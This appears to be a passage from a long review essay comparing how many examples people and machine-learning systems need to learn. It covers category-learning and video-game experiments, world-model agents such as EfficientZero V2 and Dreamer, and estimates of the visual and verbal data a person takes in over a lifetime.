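*Can Humans Do Less-Than-One-Shot Learning?* (Malaviya, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2022) also measures agreement. In it, 70 adults had to learn three categories from two examples, which were stick-figure dinosaurs with stated ancestries. For instance, one might descend entirely from species 3, and the other be a quarter species 1, half species 2 and a quarter species 3. People then assigned 40 new dinosaurs, blended from pairs like these, to the species they thought closest.

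People who repeated the task with a second set of dinosaurs but the same ancestries gave the matching answer 74 percent of the time, and two people given the same ancestries agreed 68 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. The model that best fitted people's choices estimates a typical member of each species, including species it has not been shown, and compares new dinosaurs with those typical members.

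Networks can do something similar, but the small number of examples is misleading. Malaviya and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network learned to recognise the ten handwritten digits from five artificial images with mixed labels. The researchers had made those images by compressing a large set of real ones.

### Which rules suit which learner

Rule-learning tasks let researchers see exactly which assumptions help. In *Human vs. supervised machine learning*, Kühl, Goutier and colleagues (2020) showed 44 people three-by-three grids of black and white squares, some of which followed a hidden rule. People began with five labelled grids and received five more each round, up to 50, sorting new grids as they went. Three simple algorithms, including a small neural network, started with no prior knowledge and learned from up to 100 labelled grids.

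One rule was that exactly five squares had to be black. People scored 90 percent or more from 15 examples onward. All three algorithms still did no better than chance after 100 examples, almost a fifth of the 512 possible grids. Changing any one square of a grid with five black squares breaks the rule, so the grids most like a correct one are incorrect. This misleads any learner that expects similar grids to have the same label. Someone who thinks of counting the black squares has only ten possible totals to consider, from zero to nine.

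Another rule required the grid to contain a black diagonal. A decision tree, an algorithm that applies a series of yes-or-no tests, did better than people on this rule. Both diagonals pass through the centre, so testing whether the centre square is black classifies many grids correctly. Kühl and colleagues suggest that people had trouble seeing squares that touch only at their corners as a line. On all the rules, people stopped improving after about 20 examples, which the researchers attribute to overloaded memory, though fatigue may have contributed.

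Children learn some categories better than networks do and others worse. In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) showed six pairs of invented objects to 24 children aged five to seven and told them which objects were "modis" in one, three or all six pairs. The children then picked out the modis among 12 new objects. When the two objects in a pair were easy to compare and only one pair was labeled, children scored 100 percent on categories defined by shape and networks scored 53 percent. On categories defined by size, children scored 69 percent and networks 91 percent. When the objects were harder to compare and all six pairs were labeled, children scored 48 percent on size and networks 100 percent.

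The children and the networks learned from the same six pairs, but the networks had two advantages. They went through the pairs 200 times, whereas the children saw each one for six seconds. When a pair had no label, the networks also received a signal showing whether the two objects were of the same kind, while the children heard only "Look at these!" The networks still did worse than the children on shape.

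### Made-up instructions and number puzzles

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, tested whether people could combine new concepts. They taught people a miniature language in which instructions made of nonsense words stood for rows of coloured circles. If "dax" meant a red circle, "dax fep" might mean three red circles. Other words made two colours alternate or reversed the order of the phrases on either side. People studied 14 instructions in all, including two examples of each word that, like "fep", acted on other words.

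On new instructions that used one of these words, people produced the whole row correctly 84.3 percent of the time. On instructions that combined several of the words, they were correct 76 percent of the time, and they did nearly as well on instructions longer than any they had studied. Lake and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or didn't finish the study phase. With everyone included, accuracy on the one-word instructions is still 72 percent.

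They also trained recurrent neural networks, a type common in language processing before transformers, on the same 14 instructions. After 10,000 presentations, about 700 passes through the material, no network got more than 2.5 percent of the new instructions right. This is the clearest gap in generalisation in any of these experiments, because the networks had far more practice than people did and learned almost nothing that they could apply to new instructions.

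People's errors reflected their assumptions. In about a quarter of the errors, people translated each word into exactly one circle, and when a word should have reversed the order, they often kept the original order. In a follow-up, 20 of 22 people who knew that "dax" meant red gave the new word "zup" a different meaning, even though nothing ruled out a synonym. These assumptions suit human languages, which the networks had never encountered. People could also look at the study instructions throughout the test, so they had to remember little.

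In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?* (2021), Nam and McClelland studied a task that depended on explanation. They gave 271 people with no experience of Sudoku a short tutorial on one way to work out a missing digit, using a single example. The participants then solved 25 practice puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and 64 test puzzles that changed the digits, the position of the missing digit, or whether to look along a row or a column.

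Only 88 people mastered the technique during practice. About a third of them seem to have used it from the first practice puzzle, and 93 percent by the tenth. New digits made no difference to them, and switching between rows and columns lowered their accuracy only to 85 percent at first.

The comparison network was one of the best available for Sudoku. It needed 300 different puzzles, presented tens of thousands of times in total, to match these 88 people. It then solved puzzles with new positions almost perfectly, because its design treats all positions alike, but solved none with new digits. Nam and McClelland then altered the network to treat all digits alike. The altered network needed only 25 different puzzles, the number the people had practised on, and generalised to new digits.

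The altered network still needed 40,000 presentations, with each puzzle repeated about 1,600 times. It matched the successful people in the number of distinct samples it needed, but only because its designers had built in the knowledge that digits are interchangeable. People worked this out for themselves or already knew it.

Nam and McClelland compared the network with only the most successful third of their participants, and people would look much worse in a comparison that included all 271. Unlike the participants, the network had no tutorial, and it could not have used one. Forty participants reported taking neither algebra nor geometry in high school, and none of them mastered the technique. That may be because the courses teach people to follow a general procedure, or because people who are good at such puzzles are more likely to take the courses.

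### Networks that make the same mistakes as people

A network that starts from random weights can keep up with people if it doesn't have to work out which features to look at. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 207 people sort cartoon bugs into good and bad. There were eight bugs, one for each combination of two body patterns, two types of antennae and two wing shapes. One feature gave the right answer for six of them and the wrong answer for the other two. Each person had 240 trials with feedback. The researchers trained a separate small network on each person's trials, in the same order, adjusting its weights once per trial.

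People and networks both learned the simple rule first and applied it to the exceptions as well. When exceptions were mixed in from the start, people got 44 percent of them right over the first 48 trials, which is worse than guessing. All 63 networks trained on this mixture also fell below chance on the exceptions. Starting with bugs that followed the rule and gradually adding exceptions helped both kinds of learner, and the opposite order hurt both. The table gives the share whose answers in a final test showed that they had learned the rule and its exceptions:

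| Order of training | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptions added gradually | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| Exceptions mixed in throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Exceptions withdrawn gradually | 19.4% | 29.2% |

The similar learning speed is an unsurprising part of this resemblance, because Rubruck and colleagues chose the learning rate, amount of random noise and rate of careless errors that best reproduced people's average accuracy. The benefit of adding exceptions gradually is better evidence, because it appeared in 34 of the 35 settings they tried. The networks also received each bug as three numbers, one per feature, whereas people had to look at a picture and notice what mattered. The final test used the same eight bugs as the training, so it measured how fast people and networks learned but not whether they could generalise.

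Practice on one task can make a related task slower to learn if it has taught the learner to ignore something that now matters. In a second experiment, with 1,027 people, some practised before the main task on different bugs, using a rule based on one feature, while others used a rule that combined two. When exceptions were mixed in throughout, 41.7 percent of the first group had learned the rule and its exceptions by the end of training, compared with 51.4 percent of the second. Adding exceptions gradually raised these figures to 78.8 and 73.4 percent, a larger gain for the first group, which had more to unlearn. Networks showed the same pattern.

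### What pretraining changes

Pretraining accounts for much of the difference between these results. Networks without it failed almost completely at counting and at following made-up instructions, and did well only when their designers had built in the right features or symmetries. Networks pretrained on ImageNet matched people on new objects within a few dozen images, and some overtook them. People still did better on the first few images and at recognising objects whose appearance had changed.

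No choice of starting point makes the comparison entirely fair. A network with random weights is compared with adults who have been seeing, counting and talking for decades. Huber and colleagues used ImageNet in the hope of giving their networks some of what adults already know about objects, but its million labelled pictures provide far more labels than anyone receives in a lifetime and no experience of handling objects. Another difference is that they flashed images for a fraction of a second to isolate fast recognition, which left people no time to reason about what they saw. Nam and McClelland gave people time and explanations for their puzzles, which tested a different ability.

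Today's models start with far more pretraining than ImageNet provides. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, classified new pictures after being given five labelled pictures of each kind of object, without any change to its weights. It got 80 to 100 percent right on four collections of closely similar categories. Hiding the category names made little difference, but a model that learned to recognise the objects during pretraining could still match them under any label. LIVECell, a collection of microscope images of cells, gives better evidence that the model learned from the examples. Without them it did little better than chance there, so it must have used the five pictures of each kind to learn to tell the cells apart. Nobody gave the same pictures to people, so it isn't known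 whether they would have needed fewer.

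## Prior knowledge and planning in unfamiliar video games

In the experiments with invented objects and rules, researchers chose the examples and usually gave the right answers. People who start an unfamiliar video game without instructions get much less help. They have to take actions to learn which figure they control, what everything else on the screen does and what counts as winning. Researchers can also redraw a game or change one rule at a time. These features make games useful for testing two explanations of why people learn quickly: they already know a lot about how any world works, and they plan by imagining what their actions will do.

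### Fifteen minutes of Atari

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, had 127 people each play an Atari game they had never tried, for at least 15 minutes. The players knew only that the controls were the arrow keys and the space bar. The researchers compared the players' scores with published scores for Double DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate how many points each possible action will eventually bring and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. They picked two games in which people beat the fully trained network, Frostbite and Venture, and two in which it beats people, Amidar and Stargunner.

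People did better than random play within a minute. Within a few minutes, they passed the score the network reached after 115 hours of play in all four games. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed the score it reached after 920 hours. In every game but Amidar, they took at most 15 minutes to match a game tester who had practised for two hours.

Two features of the comparison favour people. First, the human curves show each person's best score so far, which can only rise, while the tester's score is an average over 20 games. This difference could not produce a gap of several hundredfold. Second, and more important, people start with a working visual system, whereas the network has to learn to see while it learns to play, as Tsividis and colleagues point out.

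The researchers then looked for the source of people's speed in Frostbite, where the player hops across drifting ice floes to build an igloo. One group played a version with blurred animals, so that a bird or a fish was just a coloured blob. Another group read the game's original manual first, and a third watched a recording, 86 seconds long, of a fairly good player. These are the average scores in each group's first game:

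| Group | Average score in the first game |
|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 356 |
| Blurred animals | 417 |
| Watched another player | 1,144 |
| Read the manual | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Knowing about real birds doesn't help much in Frostbite, because its birds, unlike real ones, can push the player around. Watching someone play or reading the manual gave beginners scores that uninstructed players reached only after about five minutes. People who watched might have copied what they saw, but a manual contains no moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues suggest that readers used the manual to build a model of how the game works, then used that model to play. Similarly, in the reaching experiment, people who were told about a rotated cursor compensated for it almost at once.

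### Redrawing a game to hide its meaning

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much prior knowledge helps people play an unfamiliar game. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders between platforms, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and opens a door. They then redrew it or changed its physics to make players' knowledge unusable one piece at a time, keeping the shortest route to the door the same in every version. A new group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible.

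| Version | What players could no longer rely on | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders drawn as plain blocks | What things mean | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Spikes and monster drawn as treats, key and door as dangers | What things mean, now reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among identical decoys | Which things are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
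| Empty space filled with platform-like textures | What they can stand on or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder different | That similar things behave alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | How to use a ladder | 3.6 | 6 |
| Whole screen turned by 90 degrees | Which way things fall | about 3 | |
| Arrow keys reversed | Which key does what | about 3 | |
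| All the visual cues hidden together | All the visual knowledge above | about 20 | 40 |

Knowing what objects are helps people decide what to do and in what order. Almost everyone took the key before going to the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks. The blocks still stood out from the background, so players knew where to look next. Adding decoys removed that help and slowed players more than the loss of meaning had. Psychologists call the actions that an object makes possible, such as standing on a platform, its affordances. When textures hid these, players struggled at first, but once they had climbed one ladder they could recognise the others. When every ladder looked different, players had to work out each one separately, and progress stayed slow all the way to the top.

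The most general assumptions were therefore the most valuable: that distinct things are worth investigating and that similar things behave alike. Infants seem to acquire these assumptions before they learn what particular objects are for. Similarly, in the learning theory set out earlier, vague knowledge that rules out most possibilities reduces the number of examples needed far more than detailed knowledge does.

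Hiding everything probably slows players more than the 20-minute average suggests. So many people gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and players had at most 30 minutes, so the slowest are likely to be missing from the average. Many who finished said they had done it only by memorising the game.

Dubey and colleagues tested whether redrawing a game might make it harder for any learner, whatever it knows. They used a network rewarded for reaching situations it couldn't predict, a form of artificial curiosity, and gave it a smaller game because the main one was too hard for it. Hiding meaning, objects or affordances had no significant effect on the network, but hiding similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed. This exception makes sense because a convolutional network applies the same feature detectors everywhere on the screen, which builds in an assumption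 of similarity.

People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 key presses, and in about 6,500 when new textures hid the meaning and affordances of its objects. The network needed about 4 million with either set of textures, which is roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed with the original textures and roughly 600 times as many with the new ones. Nobody played the smaller game with every cue hidden. If hiding them all had slowed people about elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would have needed about 33,000 key presses, and the network would still have needed about 120 times as many.

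That remaining factor could come from a better way of learning, or from knowledge the experiment did not remove. The players still had their eyesight, sense of space and years of keyboard practice, and they still expected things to fall and games to have goals. The researchers also made a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they found it extremely hard even though they had played earlier versions hundreds of times. This suggests that the leftover knowledge helps a great deal, though only the researchers played that version.

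Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, a robot stood near a princess, and the empty space around them held hidden rewards. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

The MIT master's thesis *On sample efficiency in artificial and biological agents* (Prinster, 2019) aims to measure the raw difference in sample efficiency between artificial and biological learners. Both go through initial learning stages before they are compared on a set of tasks, each requiring a different aspect of general intelligence. However, no initial stage can match the experience of a childhood. If the biological learners still know more when the test begins, the measured difference is an upper limit on the difference in learning ability.

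People seldom know an unfamiliar game's particular rules in advance. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that come without instructions. Players recognised a rule before seeing it operate in only 57 of 1,425 cases, or 4 percent. In about a quarter of the sessions, players compared the game to something outside it, such as a teleporting pipe from the Mario games, and some of these guesses were wrong. Players may also have thought of analogies without mentioning them, so a quarter is a minimum. Their knowledge mostly helped them notice and interpret events in the game, which they still had to trigger themselves.

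### A program that starts with human assumptions

If people learn new games quickly mainly because of a few general assumptions, a machine that starts with those assumptions should learn about as fast. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built such a machine, the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent (EMPA), and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple games. All objects appeared as coloured squares, with the colours shuffled for each player, so nobody could tell what an object was from its appearance.

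EMPA assumes that a game consists of kinds of object, each with its own way of moving. Some objects chase or flee. Things affect one another only by touching, and the same contact always has the same effect. The game ends when the number of objects of some kind falls to zero. With ten kinds of object, these assumptions still allow more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ different games. EMPA treats all of them as equally likely at the start and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

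$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\,p(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is one possible description of the game, $s$ is everything that has happened on the screen, and $a$ is the player's actions. A description becomes more probable the better it predicted what happened. If the player touches a blue square and the square vanishes, that rules out every description in which blue squares are walls. Identifying one game among $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ takes the equivalent of about 125 yes-or-no answers, so a few hundred well-chosen actions can be enough.

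EMPA's other two parts choose its actions. The exploring part looks for pairs of object types that have never touched and sets the goal of bringing them together. The planning part takes the most probable description, simulates many sequences of moves and picks a promising one. Because some of these games rarely reward the player, the planner adds points for completing a step toward winning and for getting closer to the next step.

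The researchers measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{L}{N} \times \frac{L}{S}$$

where $L$ is the number of levels the learner won, $N$ is the number the game has and $S$ is the number of steps the learner took. A learner therefore scores well by getting far and by getting there quickly. On 79 of the 90 games, EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth of people's and ten times people's. It did better than people on about two-thirds of the games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game called Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. The network took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and hadn't solved the others after a million.

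Removing parts of EMPA showed that its assumptions alone were not enough. When the researchers replaced its directed exploration with occasional random moves, it failed completely at many games. A player who knows that objects matter but moves at random will rarely carry a key past moving enemies to a door. EMPA also failed at some games when they removed any one of the shortcuts in its planner.

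EMPA's advantage over the network comes partly from what its designers gave it. It receives a list of the objects and their positions instead of a picture. It also describes games in a subset of the Video Game Description Language, in which all 90 games were written, so it can nearly always express the correct description of a game. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that it might not do as well in a world that fits its hypotheses less closely. Their result therefore shows that assumptions of this kind are sufficient for learning such games at human speed, but not how people come to have them.

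According to *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024), people's built-in notions of physics suit classic games well because designers made the games easy to understand across languages and ages.

### Learning a model of the game from scratch

A neural network can also learn a world model of a game, which predicts what will happen after each possible action.

Double DQN has no world model and is therefore called model-free. It learns from the rule that an action is worth its immediate reward $r$ plus the value of the best action available afterward:

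$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

In this equation, $s$ is the current situation, $s'$ is the next one, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest version, the network learns backward from a reward, one step at a time. If a door gives a reward 30 moves after the player takes a key, the network first learns that the last move is good, then the move before it, and so on back to the key.

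EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shortens this process with a cycle of prediction, search, action and replay.

One part of the network compresses the screen into a short list of numbers that represents the current situation. A second part takes this list and a possible action and predicts the next list and the next reward. A third part picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points a situation is worth. Because the network predicts the next list, it never has to generate the next screen.

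The program then searches. It samples some possible actions and imagines what would follow from each, using its own predictions as if they were the game. It drops the less promising actions and spends more of its effort on the rest. An imagined path that is $H$ steps long is worth

$$\hat V = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat r_t + \gamma^{H}\hat V(\hat s_H)$$

which adds up the predicted rewards along the way and the estimated value of the place where the path ends. Suppose that $\gamma$ is 0.9, that a coin nearby gives 1 point and leads nowhere, and that a key two steps away gives nothing now but leads to a situation worth 10. The coin is worth 1 and the key $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the program goes for the key without having tried both.

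Next it takes the chosen action in the real game and stores the outcome, which is the only new information in the cycle.

Finally, EfficientZero V2 trains repeatedly on stored experience, which is called replay. It corrects its predictions to match what happened and adjusts its suggestions to match what the search chose. Old experience undervalues good positions because it comes from a time when the program played worse, so EfficientZero V2 searches again from old situations with its current model and updates their values. For recent experience, and early in training while its model is still poor, it relies more on the rewards it actually received.

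### Two hours of Atari

The standard test of this approach, Atari 100k, lets a program take 100,000 actions, about two hours of play, in each of 26 games. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to beat the human reference on this test in both mean and median score. EfficientZero V2 did better, with a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29 on a scale where random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1.

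The mean is misleading, because a few games in which machines are far better than people dominate it. Breakout and Demon Attack alone supply more than 40 percent of the total. These five games show how widely the results vary:

| Game | Random play | Human reference | EfficientZero V2 | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400 | 13.8 |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 7.4 |
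| Frostbite | 65 | 4,335 | 1,136 | 0.25 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |

EfficientZero V2 beats the human reference on 15 of the 26 games. On nine games, including Frostbite, none of the nine algorithms that Wang and colleagues list reaches the human reference. After two hours, EfficientZero V2 scored about as much on Frostbite as beginners who had watched another player for 86 seconds, and less than beginners who had read the manual.

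An agent can also do well on this test without a world model. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) combined five copies of a large model-free network and averaged their estimates to reduce noise. The combination reached 0.96 of the human score after two hours, compared with 0.84 for one copy. These figures are interquartile means, or averages of the middle half of all results, so they aren't directly comparable with those for EfficientZero V2. The network doesn't simulate possible futures when it chooses an action, but it compensates by using replay to update its weights twice for every action it takes.

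Training the five copies that produced this improvement took about eight times as much computation as training one. Making a single network five times as wide lowered the score to 0.72 and took even more computation. Feigenbaum and colleagues also note that these 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, which is one reason a good score on them doesn't imply human-like learning elsewhere.

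*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of program with 32 people who had played games like EMPA's in a brain scanner. EfficientZero V2 and Double DQN needed orders of magnitude more experience than people to win a level for the first time, even though the researchers had tried 256 settings per game to find the best version of each. EfficientZero V2 had also received three easier practice levels per game. It was slow to learn how a game worked, but once it had learned a level, it won again almost as quickly as people did, in a median of 40 steps compared with their 32.

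EMPA came much closer to people's speed and solved 64 percent of the levels, while people solved 75 percent. Eight language models that reason in text before each move also took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, without any change to their weights. However, they solved only 11 to 65 percent of the levels. They had a general description of such games, with hints about how to discover the rules, and had been pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Both kinds of program that learned new games quickly started with extensive knowledge, either from their designers or from pretraining.

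Planning can still make a large difference when one wrong move loses the game. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, a box pushed into a corner cannot be moved out. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes a model that proposes moves, draws pictures of the boards they would produce and compares the pictures before it acts. After training only on puzzles with two boxes, it solved 40 percent of harder puzzles with four, although it saw the real board only once every five moves. A planner that proposed moves without picturing their results solved 2 percent.

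### Practising inside a learned world

EfficientZero V2 simulates a few possible futures before each move. A program can also use its world model to plan during training. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the program generates many simulated runs and learns from them as extra training data, so that it can later act quickly without searching.

The Dreamer programs work this way, and their best-known test is finding a diamond in the game Minecraft. The player must complete a long series of tasks, from gathering wood to making better tools, in a landscape that is different every time. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human examples, within 100 million steps of play. That is over 4,000 times as many steps as experienced players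 need, but their count doesn't include the practice that made them experienced.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, without letting it play the game. Dreamer 4 first learned to predict the next frame of video, and then to imitate the contractors and predict when their play would be rewarded. In the last stage, it practised inside its own predictions, starting from moments in the recordings, and became more likely to make the choices that led to better predicted outcomes.

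The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games in new worlds. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90 percent of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29 percent and found a diamond in 0.7 percent. Another program started from Gemma 3, a pretrained model of images and language, and learned to imitate the same recordings. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games. Practice in imagination helped more with harder goals. The researchers gave Dreamer 4 a fixed sequence of intermediate tasks during the test, so it didn't have to discover what leads to a diamond.

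The model learned much from watching gameplay. When the researchers hid the contractors' key presses for all but 100 of the 2,541 hours, it still predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as it did when it had all of them. People also learn about Frostbite by watching somebody else play.

The usefulness of imagined practice depends on the accuracy of the model that generates it. Dreamer 4 can use only the last 9.6 seconds when making predictions, and the items a player is carrying sometimes change in them for no reason. Errors also build up over an imagined run, because each prediction starts from the last one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that the program reaches only after its behaviour has changed. As the program improves, it moves away from the experience that its model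 learned from. One remedy is to let the program act, add the results to the model's training data and repeat, but this requires new real samples.

### Whether imagined samples should count

Counting only real actions makes these programs look very efficient, but Byrnes argues that their imagined samples should count too. In simulated robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 imagines 32 situations for each decision. If it did the same in Atari, two hours of play would involve 100,000 real situations and 3.2 million imagined ones, and the repeated searches during replay would add many more.

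People seem to rehearse as well. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, replays recent experience during rest, and people can imagine the result of an action before they take it. Kelsey Allen, Kevin Smith and Joshua Tenenbaum studied this kind of imagination in 2020 with the Virtual Tools game. The player sees a simple physical scene, picks one of three objects and decides where to drop it, for example to knock a ball into a container. People solve many of these puzzles in a handful of attempts. The researchers reproduced this with a program that generates a few plausible actions, roughly simulates the physics of each, tries the best one and adjusts its choices after a failure. This is only indirect evidence that people do something similar, because a different process could produce the same attempts.

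If a comparison leaves out the samples people imagine, it should also leave out the ones a machine imagines. Nobody knows how to count people's imagined samples, but we can estimate a rough limit for deliberate imagination. Someone who pictured ten possible futures every second for two hours would picture 72,000, a small fraction of 3.2 million. People therefore probably need far fewer imagined samples than these programs do, unless much of the brain's simulation is unconscious and runs in parallel.

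A learner produces imagined samples from its real samples and prior knowledge, so they add no new information about the world. The number of real samples therefore measures how much the learner had to find out, and the number of imagined samples measures how much computation it used to work out the consequences. Someone who wants to know whether a robot will break too many dishes while it learns needs the number of real samples. Byrnes's objection is strongest as a claim about the number of imagined samples.

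This argument applies only to a model that the learner built from its own experience. A simulator written by engineers counts as prior knowledge, because it supplies knowledge of physics that the learner never had to gather. OpenAI's robot hand practiced for 13,000 simulated years in such a simulator, and EMPA likewise plans with the games' own rules of movement and collision. Dreamer 4 is a third case, because it took no actions of its own while learning but built its model from 2,541 hours of other people's play.

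## How far lifetime experience and model size explain the gap

An adult who tries an unfamiliar game has been awake for more than 100,000 hours and has far more brain connections than the largest AI models are thought to have weights. Either fact might explain why people need so few samples, since the hours could amount to a long pretraining run and larger networks generally need less data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argues that neither explanation is nearly enough.

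### Words by the lifetime and examples by the skill

Patel's first argument is the gap in words between people and models. He estimates that a person encounters 200 million words by adulthood, assuming about 2,000 an hour, and that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. For a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, the gap is 250,000-fold.

The human figure is probably a little high. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of 2 to 7 million words a year for children, or 36 to 126 million by age 18. Correcting the figure would widen the gap, but even a factor of five hardly matters when the gap is a factor of hundreds of thousands.

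Patel's second argument compares how people and models learn new skills after their general education. AI companies pay lawyers, consultants and specialists in formatting documents to write example solutions and scoring guides. By his estimate, each skill takes the work of at least hundreds of experts. A model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. So even if the trillions of tokens in pretraining only made up for what evolution gave people, they wouldn't explain why a model needs so much more instruction and practice to learn each new skill.

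I find this the more convincing of the two arguments, because both learners bring prior knowledge to the new skill. But it relies on how many examples companies buy, which may be far more than a model needs to reach the level of a competent beginner. A company that sells one model to millions of customers wants it to handle nearly every variant of a task, and can spread the cost of the examples over all of them. Patel doesn't compare people and models at a fixed level of skill.

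*Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, the LessWrong essay that disputes the driving comparison, similarly argues that pretraining text has been so plentiful that developers have had little reason to get the most out of each page. Training on the same text up to four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on four times as much new text. In a 2025 method called Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, a model learns to write one document from a related one, then generates extra training text. This gave up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much real text. Developers could use data more efficiently than they do, but savings of this size would close only a small part of a 250,000-fold gap.

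### What the eyes take in

Words are a small part of what a child experiences. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has received about 57 times as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. The LessWrong essay extends his calculation to the age of 12 and corrects three of its inputs:

| | LeCun's figures | Corrected figures |
|---|---|---|
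| Nerve fibres per eye | 1 million | 1 million |
| Information per fibre | 80 bits a second | 10 bits a second |
| Multiplier for having two eyes | 2 | 1.2 |
| Total information | 160 million bits a second | 12 million bits a second |
| Waking time by age 12 | 200 million seconds | 200 million seconds |
| Visual input by age 12 | 4,000 terabytes | 300 terabytes |
| Text used to train a large model | 20 terabytes | 80 terabytes |

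The rate per fibre makes the most difference. It comes from recordings of guinea pig retinas, which Koch and colleagues used in 2006 to estimate that a human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits a second. The multiplier for two eyes falls because they see much the same scene. The text total rises because the largest openly documented training sets have grown to about 40 trillion tokens, at two bytes each.

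The advantage of about 200 times that LeCun gives the 12-year-old then shrinks to about four. The essay also gives a ratio of 15, assuming that text contains only about 4 bits of real information per token. That comparison favours vision, because it removes the predictable part of the text but not of what a child sees. A kitchen looks nearly the same from one second to the next, and the retina's compression removes only some of that repetition.

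Patel's own allowance for the senses is far smaller. At two bytes per token, 300 terabytes is 150 trillion tokens, 3,000 times the 50 billion in the middle of his range. His figure works out at about 130 tokens per waking second, compared with about 750,000 for the retinal figure. By his count, people learn from a thousandth as much data as a language model, but by the retinal count they have received more than the model by the age of 12.

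Neither count is obviously right. The retinal rate measures what the optic nerve carries, but the brain may discard much of that, and 130 tokens a second may leave out detail that matters. Byrnes adds that a fair comparison would also include the models' training images.

### People who grow up without sight or hearing

Byrnes and Patel both object that people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else. If people learned quickly because they had taken in large amounts of visual data, blind people should learn much more slowly. Byrnes extends the point to deafblind people, and Patel to deaf people who use only sign language and reading. Patel argues that these deaf people take in far fewer than 200 million words and still have full general intelligence.

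The strength of the objection depends on how much of a person's sensory data is visual. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that the figure is over 99 percent. If so, a blind 12-year-old has received at most about 3 terabytes, less than 4 percent of the 80 terabytes of text. The LessWrong essay's guess is that the other senses might carry about as much data as vision, so the blind child would still have some 300 terabytes. Either way, blind people show that general intelligence doesn't require visual data.

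Blind children's learning doesn't show that language alone is enough. Three terabytes is still equivalent to 1.5 trillion tokens, or 7,500 times Patel's word count. A blind child handles cups, spills water, climbs stairs and learns what happens after each action, which a model trained only on text never does. Touch can also teach much of what sight teaches about objects. The useful part of sensory experience could be small in bits and still matter a great deal.

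The claim about deaf people is weaker. A deaf child who grows up among fluent signers sees conversation all day, so there is no obvious reason to think the child takes in far less language than a hearing child. Neither Patel nor Byrnes cites a study that compares how many samples blind, deaf and other people need to learn the same new task.

### Language models trained on 100 million words

Researchers can also train a model on about as many words as a child hears. The BabyLM challenge, a competition that began in 2023, limits entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a smaller track. According to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), a 13-year-old may have encountered about 100 million words. The organisers' training text includes transcripts of conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and a simplified version of Wikipedia.

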